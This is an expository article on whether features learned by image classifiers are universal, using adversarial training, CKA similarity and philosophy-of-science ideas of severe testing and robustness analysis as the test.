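# Adversarially robust versus standard training as a test of which learned features are universal

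## Background: features, universality and adversarial training

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", to a picture. Under standard training, engineers adjust the network's weights until it makes as few errors as possible on a large set of labelled photographs. Under adversarial training, they adjust the weights so that the network still gives the right label after someone has altered each photograph slightly, in the way most likely to cause an error. Even with the same photographs, labels and network design, the two procedures produce networks that rely on different properties of the image. This difference bears on a question in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside. Separately trained networks often contain similar parts, and researchers want to know how much of that similarity comes from the visual world and how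 much from a shared training method.

### Features and the curve detector

A network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer has many neurons, and each neuron computes a number, called its activation, from the activations in the previous layer. The activations an image produces in a layer are that layer's representation of the image. Most comparisons between networks use the last layer before the classification step.

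*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treats features as the basic units of a neural network. A feature is a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination of the layer's neurons, and is often a single neuron. It takes a single value for any given image.

Their best-studied example is the curve detector. InceptionV1, a well-known image classifier, has a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most to curves at one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Curve Detectors*. They generated images to activate a neuron as strongly as possible, and got curves every time. They labelled more than 800 image patches by hand and compared the labels with one neuron's activations. They also drew artificial curves, which raised activations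 to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average. The network developed these curve detectors even though it was trained only to name objects.

The same experiments showed that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues also noticed that curve detectors respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve. They called this oddity "combing" and asked whether it would persist in networks that resist adversarial attack.

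### The universality hypothesis

Olah and colleagues' universality hypothesis is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. As evidence, they reported curve detectors in four network designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They also found some low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, instead of the more usual ImageNet, which is mostly objects.

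They called this evidence anecdotal and left open whether simple low-level features are the rule or the exception. If the hypothesis holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it across networks. If it is mostly false, they would have to study each important network separately.

Olah and colleagues themselves pointed out that correlated activations can be misleading evidence that two networks share a feature. One network might contain a detector for fur texture and another a detector for dog bodies. Their activations would rise and fall together on most photographs, so a researcher who looked only at the correlation would mistake them for the same feature.

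In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis: weak universality, the claim that networks converge on similar algorithms, and strong universality, the claim that the internal representations themselves converge. They judge the strong version to have less support, partly because its evidence usually comes from numerical similarity scores that recent studies have found fragile.

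Any version of the claim that a feature is "universal" needs to specify the range of networks it covers. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke down the representations of 162 vision models into 50 components each and scored every component by how consistently it reappeared in the other models. The scores ran from near zero to 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect recurrence, and a different set of models could have given different scores. A universal feature is therefore best understood as one that recurs in independently trained networks across a stated range of training conditions, with a wider range supporting a stronger claim.

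### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong answer. People could hardly see the changes, but AlexNet labelled a series of unrelated photographs altered in this way "ostrich". The researchers called the altered images adversarial examples.

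Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations do. On handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (with pixels running from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times stronger made the digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still labeled about half of them correctly.

More surprisingly, the perturbations also worked on other networks. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits against one small network and tested them on a second with narrower layers, which misclassified 20.3% of them. The first network misclassified only 6.6% of the digits made against the second, but larger random noise caused no errors in either network. Some adversarial examples even caused errors in networks trained on an entirely separate set of images. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples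 are "somewhat universal", so networks share weaknesses as well as features such as curve detectors.

### Two training objectives

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a fast way to generate such images and added them to the training process. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then gave the idea the form that most later work uses. The difference from standard training comes down to one extra term:

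$$\text{Standard:}\quad \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,\big]$$

$$\text{Adversarial:}\quad \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label and *θ* the network's weights. The loss *L* grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability, and 𝔼 is an average over images. Standard training minimises the average loss on unmodified images. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after adding to each image the perturbation *δ*, of size at most *ε*, that makes the loss largest.

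The number *ε* is the perturbation radius, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation's size. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single pixel value may change by more than *ε*. Under the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes may not exceed *ε*, so an attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. A robust network, meaning one produced by adversarial training, is robust only with respect to the radius and norm used in its training.

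Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of realistic size. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with an attack called projected gradient descent:

1. Start from a random point within distance *ε* of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel so as to make the loss larger.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in that direction.
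4. If any pixel has moved further than *ε* from its original value, bring it back to the limit. (This is the "projection", in its ℓ∞ form.)
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

The training procedure then updates the weights on the altered image with its original label, as in ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values, and seven steps of size 2. Seven steps can move a pixel's value across most of its allowed 16-level range.

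An approximate maximum could miss the worst perturbation. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which suggests that a gradient-based attack would not find anything much worse. There could still be a worse perturbation that such an attack would not reach.

Adversarial training lowered their network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images to 87.3%, from 95.2% with standard training. Under a 20-step version of the attack, the robust network classified 45.8% of test images correctly.

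The extra maximum in adversarial training also changes which image features are useful to learn. Any feature that predicts the label on clean images helps under standard training, but only robust features, which still predict the label after the worst allowed perturbation, also help under adversarial training. An allowed perturbation can make the other, non-robust features useless or misleading.

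### How two networks can differ

Two trained networks can differ in four ways: the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the training images; the architecture (the number, width and type of layers); the dataset; and the training objective, which is the quantity that training minimises.

Universality studies usually vary the first three. *Zoom In* compared architectures and datasets. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues compared seeds, layer widths, architectures and two datasets. They found that networks trained on different datasets had similar early layers but dissimilar later ones. Studies that vary the objective tend to replace the task. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview of the field's theory, cites comparisons between supervised learning and self-supervised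 learning, which uses no labels. Mahner and colleagues included both kinds, along with models that learn to match images to text. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks* (2022) unusually varies all four factors and includes adversarial training.

Adversarial training is an unusual change to the objective because the network still has the same task, assigning the same labels to the same photographs. It makes more sense to count it as a change of objective than of dataset, even though the network learns from altered images. The attack computes the alterations afresh from the network's current weights, so no fixed set of images prepared in advance would do the same job.

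### Measuring agreement with CKA

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similar two networks' representations are. Given the same set of images, CKA compares the similarities between images in one network's representation with those in the other's. This avoids matching individual neurons, which wouldn't work because their numbering is arbitrary and the layers may differ in width.

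Suppose that *n* images go through both networks. Let *X* be the table of activations from the first, with one row per image and one column per neuron, and let *Y* be the table from the second. Subtract from each column its average, so that every column sums to zero. The most common version, linear CKA, is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

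where ‖·‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a table. The numerator is large when neurons in one network vary together with neurons in the other. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Reordering the neurons, rotating the whole representation or multiplying it by a constant leaves the score unchanged.

For example, two networks are shown four photographs: a cat indoors, a cat outdoors, a dog indoors and a dog outdoors. Network A has one neuron, with activation +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, so its column is (1, 1, −1, −1). Network B has the same neuron plus a second, with activation +1 for indoor scenes and −1 for outdoor ones, so its second column is (1, −1, 1, −1). All the columns already sum to zero. The dot products of A's column with B's two columns are 4 and 0, so the numerator is 4² + 0² = 16. The norms in the denominator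 are 4 for A and √(4² + 4²), or about 5.66, for B. The score is therefore 16 / (4 × 5.66), or about 0.71. B would score 1 against A if it had only the first neuron, and 0 if it had only the second.

As a basic check of CKA, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks of identical design from different seeds and looked for the layer in one network most similar to each layer in another. Using CKA, they identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% using the best of the older measures they tried.

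But CKA doesn't measure which property of the image produced the activations. Suppose A's neuron responds to a cat's ears and B's first neuron to its fur. If every cat in the test set has both, the columns are identical, and the score is the same as if both neurons responded to the same feature. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) gives eyes and ears, or wings and cockpits, as ordinary examples of features that occur together. According to *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022), such correlations lead researchers to considerably overestimate how similar networks are. That paper also introduced the modified universality hypothesis, the claim that robust networks trained on one task learn similar representations whatever their architecture or seed.

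The score can also understate similarity. A layer can store more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that CKA can then stay low between two networks that store the same features, even when those features can still be recovered.

### The question

Two standard networks trained from different seeds share an objective, so a feature that develops in both may recur because that objective rewards it. Training on a new dataset changes the images but not the objective. Adversarial training changes the objective so that it no longer rewards any property that a small perturbation can disrupt. A feature that appears under both standard and adversarial training may therefore have a better claim to be universal than one that has only been shown to recur across seeds or datasets.

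## What makes a test of universality severe

Surviving adversarial training is good evidence that a feature is universal only if a less universal feature would probably have disappeared. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo built a general account of evidence around this idea. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she writes that a claim is severely tested when it passes a test that probably would have found any flaws in it. If a method would almost certainly have produced agreement with the claim even if it were flawed, the agreement is almost no evidence for it, a situation Mayo calls "bad evidence, no test".

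Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, put the definition formally. A claim *H* passes a severe test *T* with result *x* if two conditions hold:

1. *x* agrees with *H*.
2. If *H* were false, *T* would very probably have produced a result that agrees with *H* less well than *x* does.

On this definition, severity depends on the test, the result and the claim, so the same experiment can test one claim severely and another hardly at all.

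### Difficult tests and repeated tests

Mayo and Spanos give the example of a student who scores very high on a challenging exam. The score is good evidence that she has mastered the material, because a student who hadn't mastered most of it would almost never score so high. Difficulty alone is not enough, though. An exam in a language that none of the students can read is even harder, but they would all fail it, so the examiner couldn't tell which of them had mastered the material.

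Adversarial training can be too hard to be a useful test of universality. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 128, half the range of pixel values, can turn every photograph into the same grey square. No network can then do better than guess, and no feature survives, however universal. A test that every feature fails is not severe, because it doesn't separate universal features from the rest.

A test that a few features pass by luck is harder to recognize as flawed. Suppose universal and non-universal features both pass one time in ten. Passing then agrees with universality no better than with its opposite, so the test fails the first condition. It still seems to meet the second, because a non-universal feature would fail nine times out of ten.

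Repetition alone doesn't make a test severe. A student who has memorised last year's answers will score highly every time the exam reuses last year's questions. Training more networks from new random seeds can have the same problem, because if the training objective produced the feature in the first network, it will probably produce it in the others. New seeds do guard against mistaking an accident of a single training run for something general, but once a handful of seeds has ruled that out, more add little.

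Mayo also distinguishes well-tested claims from probable ones. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed well before about 2012, when they came to regard that claim as well tested. Similarly, a researcher may have good reason to expect simple edge detectors in almost any vision network, but still test that expectation poorly by comparing networks that differ only in their random seed.

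### Universal across which networks?

Suppose every supervised network learns a feature that no self-supervised network does, such as a detector for the slight difference between two dog breeds. Networks trained on labels that distinguish the breeds have to find the difference, but networks trained without labels have no particular reason to.

This feature is universal across seeds and architectures among supervised networks, but not across training objectives. No further fact about the feature would settle which of these is its "real" status, so the word "universal" is incomplete until someone names the range. The modified universality hypothesis names its range, covering only robust networks trained on one task. Olah and colleagues' phrase "across models and tasks" is much looser.

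The range of networks that matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who inspects only supervised classifiers can expect to find the dog-breed detector in the next one. But its recurrence in those classifiers isn't enough for someone who wants to know which features networks learn because of the visual world itself.

The range also determines which experiments count as tests. Ten supervised networks trained from different seeds are a fair test of the claim that the detector recurs across seeds, but almost no test of the claim that it recurs across objectives, because they would all contain it even if the second claim were false. A self-supervised network without the detector would refute the second claim but not the first. For adversarial training, the range has to specify the norm and the perturbation radius, since a feature may survive a small radius and disappear at a larger one.

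Researchers could abuse this freedom by narrowing the range after every failure until the feature is universal within it, so that the claim could never fail. Mayo describes a similar medical scandal. From 2007 to 2010, Duke University ran trials based on a model that supposedly predicted how a patient would respond to chemotherapy. A student warned that the developers had removed more than half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. When two outside researchers, Baggerly and Coombes, kept the training and test data separate, the model's predictions were no better than chance. Researchers can avoid the same problem by fixing the range before looking at the results, or by treating a narrowed claim as a new one and testing it on new networks.

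### Rival explanations of a recurring feature

A feature that recurs may reflect structure in the visual world, such as the edges of objects. There are also less interesting explanations for recurrence, and a good test should be able to expose them.

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), argues that scientists reason this way whenever they try to get the same result by different means, a practice philosophers call robustness analysis. ("Robustness" here means the stability of a finding, not a network's resistance to attack.) On Schupbach's account, a new detection supports the favoured explanation if that explanation would lead us to expect it and some rival not yet ruled out would lead us to expect a failure.

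His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jittering in water. The cause might have been the unusual size and shape of that plant's pollen, so he tried pollen from other plants, which also moved. Another possible cause was a vital force in living matter, so he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they moved too. Once several kinds of pollen have been tested, testing another adds very little, because the vital-force explanation also predicts that it will move. Testing mineral dust can eliminate that explanation. About eighty years later, the physicist Jean Perrin drew on a long series of such experiments to conclude that the motion comes from within the liquid.

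Comparing more random seeds doesn't test why a feature recurs, because the possible causes, such as shared training data, stay the same. For each explanation of a recurring feature, the table below lists a comparison that could remove the proposed cause and show whether the feature still appears.

| Explanation of the recurrence | Change that can expose it | Changes that leave it standing |
|---|---|---|
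| Structure in the visual world | None, as it predicts recurrence under every reasonable change | All |
| Quirk of the dataset, such as boats that always appear on water | A dataset without the quirk | New seed, architecture or objective |
| Product of the objective | An objective that does not reward the feature | New seed, architecture or dataset |
| Product of the architecture, such as layers that can only combine nearby pixels | A network design without that restriction | New seed, dataset or objective |
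| Artefact of the similarity measure | A different measure, or test images that separate properties which usually occur together | Any change to training alone |

The problem in the last row needs a different remedy. Retraining the networks won't reveal that a high CKA score comes from matching an ear detector with a fur detector, but testing them on pictures of hairless cats might, because those cats have ears and no fur.

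Each change works only if it removes the suspected cause. People tend to hold the camera upright and put the subject near the middle, so two photograph datasets may share these habits. A detector that depends on them could then appear in models trained on either dataset. Similarly, a new objective may reward a feature for the same reason the old one did.

If a feature recurs in a network trained with both a new dataset and a new objective, that is evidence against two rival explanations, that the feature depends on the original dataset and that it depends on the original objective. But if the feature disappears, researchers would have to train more networks to tell which change was responsible.

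### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher finds a feature in one network and considers three explanations: it reflects the world, it comes from the objective, or it comes from the dataset. The researcher trains a second network with one thing changed and looks for the feature again. The first three columns of numbers give the probability of finding it under each explanation.

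| What changes | Reflects the world | Product of the objective | Product of the dataset | Ratio, world to objective | Ratio, world to dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Dataset | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.13 | 4.5 |
| Objective | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4 | 1 |

The last two columns are likelihood ratios. Each is the probability that a feature recurs if it reflects the world, divided by the probability that it recurs under a rival explanation. If the feature does recur, the ratio multiplies the odds in favour of the first explanation over the rival, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

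Suppose two explanations of a feature are equally likely at first: it reflects the world, or it is a product of the training objective. Finding the feature again under a new seed raises the probability that it reflects the world from 50% to about 51%. Finding it with a new dataset raises the probability to 53%, and with a new objective to 80%. If the rival explanation is instead that the feature is a product of the dataset, a new objective leaves the probability at 50% and a new dataset raises it to 82%. How severe a test is therefore depends on which rival explanation it is testing against.

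If all three explanations start out equally likely, passing one test leaves the probability that the feature reflects the world below 50%. The probability is 44% if the feature recurs under a new objective, because the dataset explanation is still just as likely, and 47% if it recurs under a new dataset. If the feature passes both tests, and the two results are independent under each explanation, the probability rises to 69%.

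A feature's disappearance under a new objective is also evidence. A feature that reflects the world disappears with probability 0.2, and one produced by the original objective disappears with probability 0.8, so disappearance divides the odds that the feature reflects the world by four. This evidence isn't conclusive, because one in five of the features that reflect the world would also disappear.

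These figures measure something slightly different from Mayo and Spanos's second condition, which concerns only how often a false claim would fail. A change of objective has a 20% chance of exposing a feature that comes from the dataset, but it would eliminate a genuinely universal feature just as often, so the ratio is 1. Because the ratio includes both error rates, it helps guard against tests that are merely difficult. The actual sizes of the effects of seeds, datasets and objectives have to be measured.

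### When agreement counts for less

Biologists have to simplify their mathematical models, so any result might come from a simplification. In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins proposed deriving the same result from several models that simplify in different ways. His line "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" is the best-known slogan for this method, called robustness analysis.

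Wimsatt, in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), gave a simple mathematical reason for requiring independent methods. If *m* methods each fail with probability *p*, and their failures are independent, they all fail together with probability *p*ᵐ. Three such methods that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in a thousand. If they share a single cause of failure, they could still all fail together one time in ten.

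Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, reviewing the later debate in *Robustness analysis* (2023), report that philosophers have struggled to say what it means for models to be independent. Models of the same thing have to share some assumptions, and Orzack and Sober objected in 1993 that models may agree only because of what they have in common, not because of anything about the world. Houkes and colleagues add that comparing many modelling frameworks may ease this worry, but that adding more models does not in itself make a result better supported.

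Shared assumptions have misled biologists in the laboratory as well. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon (2017) describe the mesosome, a supposed structure inside bacteria. In 1960 Fitz-James reported seeing mesosomes with both electron and light microscopes, after preserving the bacteria in several ways, and other biologists spent years trying to work out their function. Most scientists now believe that preparing the samples created the mesosomes. Stegenga and Menon call a shared step of this kind an inferential bottleneck.

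An argument is weaker when all its evidence depends on one method, but its conclusion may still be true. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty offered six kinds of evidence that the substance that transforms one type of bacterium into another is DNA. All six relied on the same purification method, and critics replied that it might have left traces of protein. Their objection to the evidence was fair, but the substance was DNA. Similarly, a feature that researchers have found only in standard networks may be universal, even though agreement among those networks is weak evidence that it is.

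Stegenga and Menon also point out that a shared assumption does no harm if it is beyond serious doubt. For example, it doesn't matter that all the networks in a comparison rely on the same rules of arithmetic. A shared training objective is a problem because it is one of the rival explanations for why the networks learn the same features.

Researchers may multiply likelihood ratios only if the results are independent of one another both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. In the invented example, 45 new seeds would together give a ratio of about 4, as much as one change of objective, if these conditions held, but they probably don't. Suppose that 95% of the features produced by the objective recur under every seed and the other 5% under none, and that the split for features that reflect the world is 98% and 2%. Then the first new seed provides all the evidence that seeds can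 provide, and 45 of them still give a ratio of 1.03.

When two pieces of evidence are dependent, they can even support the opposite of what each supports alone. In Stegenga and Menon's imaginary murder case, the culprit has blond hair and type A blood. Among suspects from La Jolla, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% for each trait among the other suspects. Either trait alone therefore raises the probability that the culprit is from La Jolla. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two together lower it. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived, but it is a reason for caution about the 69% figure above, which was calculated on the assumption that recurrence across datasets and across objectives were independent.

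Schupbach doubts that independence is the right requirement. The experiments on Brownian motion shared most of their equipment and conditions, and each was valuable because it differed in one way that eliminated one rival explanation. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, similarly argues that varying only the parts of a model that researchers already expected to be irrelevant adds negligible support. This applies well to seeds, since few people expect a common feature to depend on the seed.

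Philosophers disagree about whether agreement among models can be evidence in the same way as agreement among experiments. Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, argues that it can, and that the strength of the evidence depends on the same factors in both cases. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, objects that a fact about the world cannot by itself explain why several models agree, because the models must also be adequate for detecting that fact.

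Which side of this divide a trained network falls on depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a feature recurs across a stated range, each network is an observation, like another sample of dust in water. Harris's condition applies to the stronger claim that the feature reflects the visual world, because that claim assumes that training captures the world's structure and not just the habits of photographers or the choices of the people who wrote the labels.

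A standard network and a robust network often share their training photographs, labels and architecture. On Schupbach's account, this similarity is acceptable if the rival explanation for a shared feature is that the training objective rewards fragile features, since the two networks differ in exactly that respect. But both learn to predict the same labels, so a feature that exists only because of those labels, like the dog-breed detector, could appear in both networks as long as small perturbations didn't disrupt it.

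## How adversarial training selects among features

Whether a feature survives adversarial training depends on how well it predicts the label and how far an allowed perturbation can shift it toward the wrong label. A small mathematical example shows this trade-off exactly. Researchers have also looked for it in photographs by building training sets in which only one kind of feature predicts the label.

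### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Most later work takes its definitions from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider a task with two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. This is broader than the definition in *Zoom In*, because the function doesn't have to be a direction in any particular network.

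A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ \ge\ \rho \qquad\text{for some } \rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma \qquad\text{for some } \gamma>0$$

Here Δ(*x*) is the set of allowed perturbations, such as all those within radius *ε*, and "inf" means the lowest value any of them can produce. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on clean images, but its average after the attack is negative, so an attacker can make it predict the wrong class.

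### A worked example

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduces a simple task that shows how standard and adversarial training select among features. In one version, each example consists of 10,001 numbers. One is a strong feature, either +1 or −1, that equals the label 90% of the time. The other 10,000 are weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.04 times the label and a variance of 1. The attacker may change every number by up to 0.08.

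The sign of a single weak input matches the label 51.6% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Averaging all 10,000 inputs cancels most of the noise, reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√10,000, or 0.01, while the mean stays at 0.04 on the correct side of zero. The mean is therefore four standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average matches the label about 99.997% of the time.

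An attacker can shift each weak input by 0.08 against the label. This moves the mean from 0.04 on the correct side to 0.04 on the wrong side, so the average is wrong about 99.997% of the time. The same shift can only move the strong input from 1 to 0.92, so its sign never changes.

| Feature | Right on clean inputs | Right after the attack | Usefulness, clean | Usefulness after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
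| Strong input | 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| One weak input | 51.6% | 48.4% | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Average of the weak inputs | 99.997% | 0.003% | 0.97 | −0.97 |

Standard training relies on the average of the weak inputs because it carries far more evidence than the strong input. Statisticians measure evidence by how much it changes the logarithm of the odds. The strong input changes the log-odds by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, while the weak inputs together change them by 2 × 10,000 × 0.04², or 32, on a typical image. A classifier trained to make as few errors as possible on clean inputs will mostly ignore the strong input when it conflicts with the average. Tsipras and colleagues proved a version of this for a common type of linear classifier, which ends up more than 99% accurate on clean inputs and less than 1% accurate under attack.

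Adversarial training reverses the preference. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The worst perturbation pushes every input against the label by the full radius, so an input with a positive weight *w* contributes, on average,

$$w\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\,y\,x_i\,]-\varepsilon\big)$$

to the score of the correct class. For the strong input this is *w* × (0.80 − 0.08), which is positive. For a weak input it is *w* × (0.04 − 0.08), which is negative, so any weight on the weak inputs makes the classifier worse under attack. Adversarial training sets those weights to zero, and the resulting classifier is right 90% of the time with or without an attacker.

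In this model, an input stays useful under attack if its correlation with the label exceeds the perturbation radius. At a radius of 0.03, the weak inputs would still be useful, and their average would predict the label correctly about 84% of the time after the attack. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar threshold in linear classifiers that tell handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation.

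Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, object that the attacker in this task does not produce proper adversarial examples. If the strong input is already wrong and the attacker shifts the weak inputs too, everything in the image points to the other class, and it is hard to call it a mistake when the classifier chooses that class. This is a good reason not to treat the example as proof that robustness must reduce accuracy, but it doesn't affect which weights adversarial training sets to zero.

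Real neurons can also be harder to sort than these inputs. Suppose a neuron adds two signals: the outline of a cat, which is robust, and a fragile pattern unrelated to the label. The sum predicts the label, but an attacker can flip it by changing the fragile pattern. The neuron is therefore a useful, non-robust feature by the definitions above, although all its predictive power comes from the outline. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which the researcher Gabriel Goh pointed out. A neuron could thus disappear under adversarial training while another neuron still detects the robust part of what it detected.

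### Training sets with only one kind of feature

Nobody has a list of the robust features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to isolate them through a method called image inversion. They trained a robust network on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. For each target photograph in the training set, they picked another at random as the starting image and changed its pixels until the robust network's last-layer activations nearly matched those for the target. They then gave the new image the target's label. Whatever remained of the starting image had no connection with that label, so only the features that the robust network used should still predict it.

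They then built a "non-robust" dataset in the same way from a standard network, and trained new networks on each dataset using standard training. All accuracies below are for the original CIFAR-10 test photographs.

| Training | Clean | Attacked, radius 0.25 | Attacked, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
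| Standard, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, non-robust dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network trained on the robust dataset resisted attacks far better than a standard network, even though its training included no attacks. This suggests that much of a standard network's weakness comes from features available in the photographs. The network trained on the robust dataset was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, and this gap later became central to the dispute over these results.

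In their second experiment, they altered each training image slightly so that a standard network mistook it for the next class in the list, then relabelled it as that class. A person would see cats labelled "deer", deer labelled "dog" and so on. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing. Learning from the visible content of the training images would have led it to call cats deer, so its success must have come from the tiny perturbations. When they chose each image's new class at random instead, accuracy was 63.3%.

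As a control, they made the perturbations against a robust network instead. A network trained on those images got only 5.8% of ordinary photographs right. It had mostly learned the shifted labels, so it classified cats as deer, for example.

The result extends beyond CIFAR-10 to medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling test with random labels on five sets of medical images. Networks that could learn only from the perturbations beat guessing on all five. On one set of tissue images, they reached 59% accuracy, where guessing would give 11%.

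Non-robust features can also cause errors when there is no attacker. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a standard and a robust network on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. On 10.0% of them, only the standard network was right, and on 4.3%, only the robust network was. They argue that non-robust features misled the standard network on that 4.3%. When they filtered out fine detail, the standard network classified almost a third of those photographs correctly. Some of this recovery could be chance, because the network had originally got all of those photographs wrong, so changing them could only improve its score.

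### Why attacks transfer, and what new seeds miss

Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation made against one network often fools another. This may happen because both networks rely on the same non-robust feature, so a perturbation that reverses it misleads both. In the example above, any standard classifier relies on the average of the weak inputs, whatever sample it learned from, so the same shift of 0.08 fools them all.

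Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation with five network architectures. They trained each one on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary photographs. They also measured how often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled a standard network of the same architecture. As the explanation predicts, the attacks more often fooled the architectures that learned more from the perturbations.

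Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, provide more direct evidence about random seeds. They trained five copies of a standard network on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, attacked one, and measured how far the average output of the other four moved. They scaled this movement so that a score of 1 equals the typical difference between unaltered images of the two classes. At a radius of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, only 0.2% of successful attacks scored below 0.1, so nearly every perturbation that fooled one network also shifted the average output of the other four.

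Universality studies that compare only networks trained from different random seeds have a serious problem. Standard networks share non-robust features across seeds, so such a study would count them as universal, along with edges and curves, even though networks trained with a different objective may not have them.

Testing on new photographs may not expose the problem either. Ilyas and colleagues tested the networks they had trained on relabelled images on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs for the same ten classes. The networks trained on shifted labels got 44% right and those trained on random labels got 55%, so the fragile patterns are evidently present in the new photographs too. More drastic changes to the images have a larger effect. When Mouton and colleagues blurred, compressed and otherwise degraded their medical test images, robust networks beat standard ones on four of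 the five sets. On one set of eye scans, the robust network scored 61% and the standard network 28%, although the standard network had done better on clean images.

### Do other objectives learn non-robust features?

If non-robust features predict labels in real photographs, adversarial training might be discarding regularities of the visual world just because small perturbations disrupt them. People chose to make networks ignore those perturbations. One could investigate this by checking whether networks trained on entirely different objectives also learn these features.

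Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tried three training objectives that use no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered copies of a photograph similarly, masked-image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. They built robust and non-robust datasets using the method of Ilyas and colleagues, then trained a network on each dataset with each of these objectives and with ordinary supervised learning. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's representations and tested it on normal photographs.

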